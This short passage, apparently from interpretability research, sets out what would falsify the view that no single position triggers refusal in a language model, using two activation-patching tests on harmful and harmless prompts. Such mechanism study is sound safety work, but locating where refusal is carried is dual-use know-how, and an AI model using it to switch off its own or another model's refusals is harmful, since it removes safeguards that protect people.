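The view that no single place triggers refusal would be wrong if one position, at a layer well before the last, passed both patching tests in most prompts. Copying its state from a harmful prompt into a harmless one would have to make the model refuse, and replacing its state in a harmful prompt would have to stop the refusal. Both results would have to hold wherever the neutral phrase and sentence appeared.
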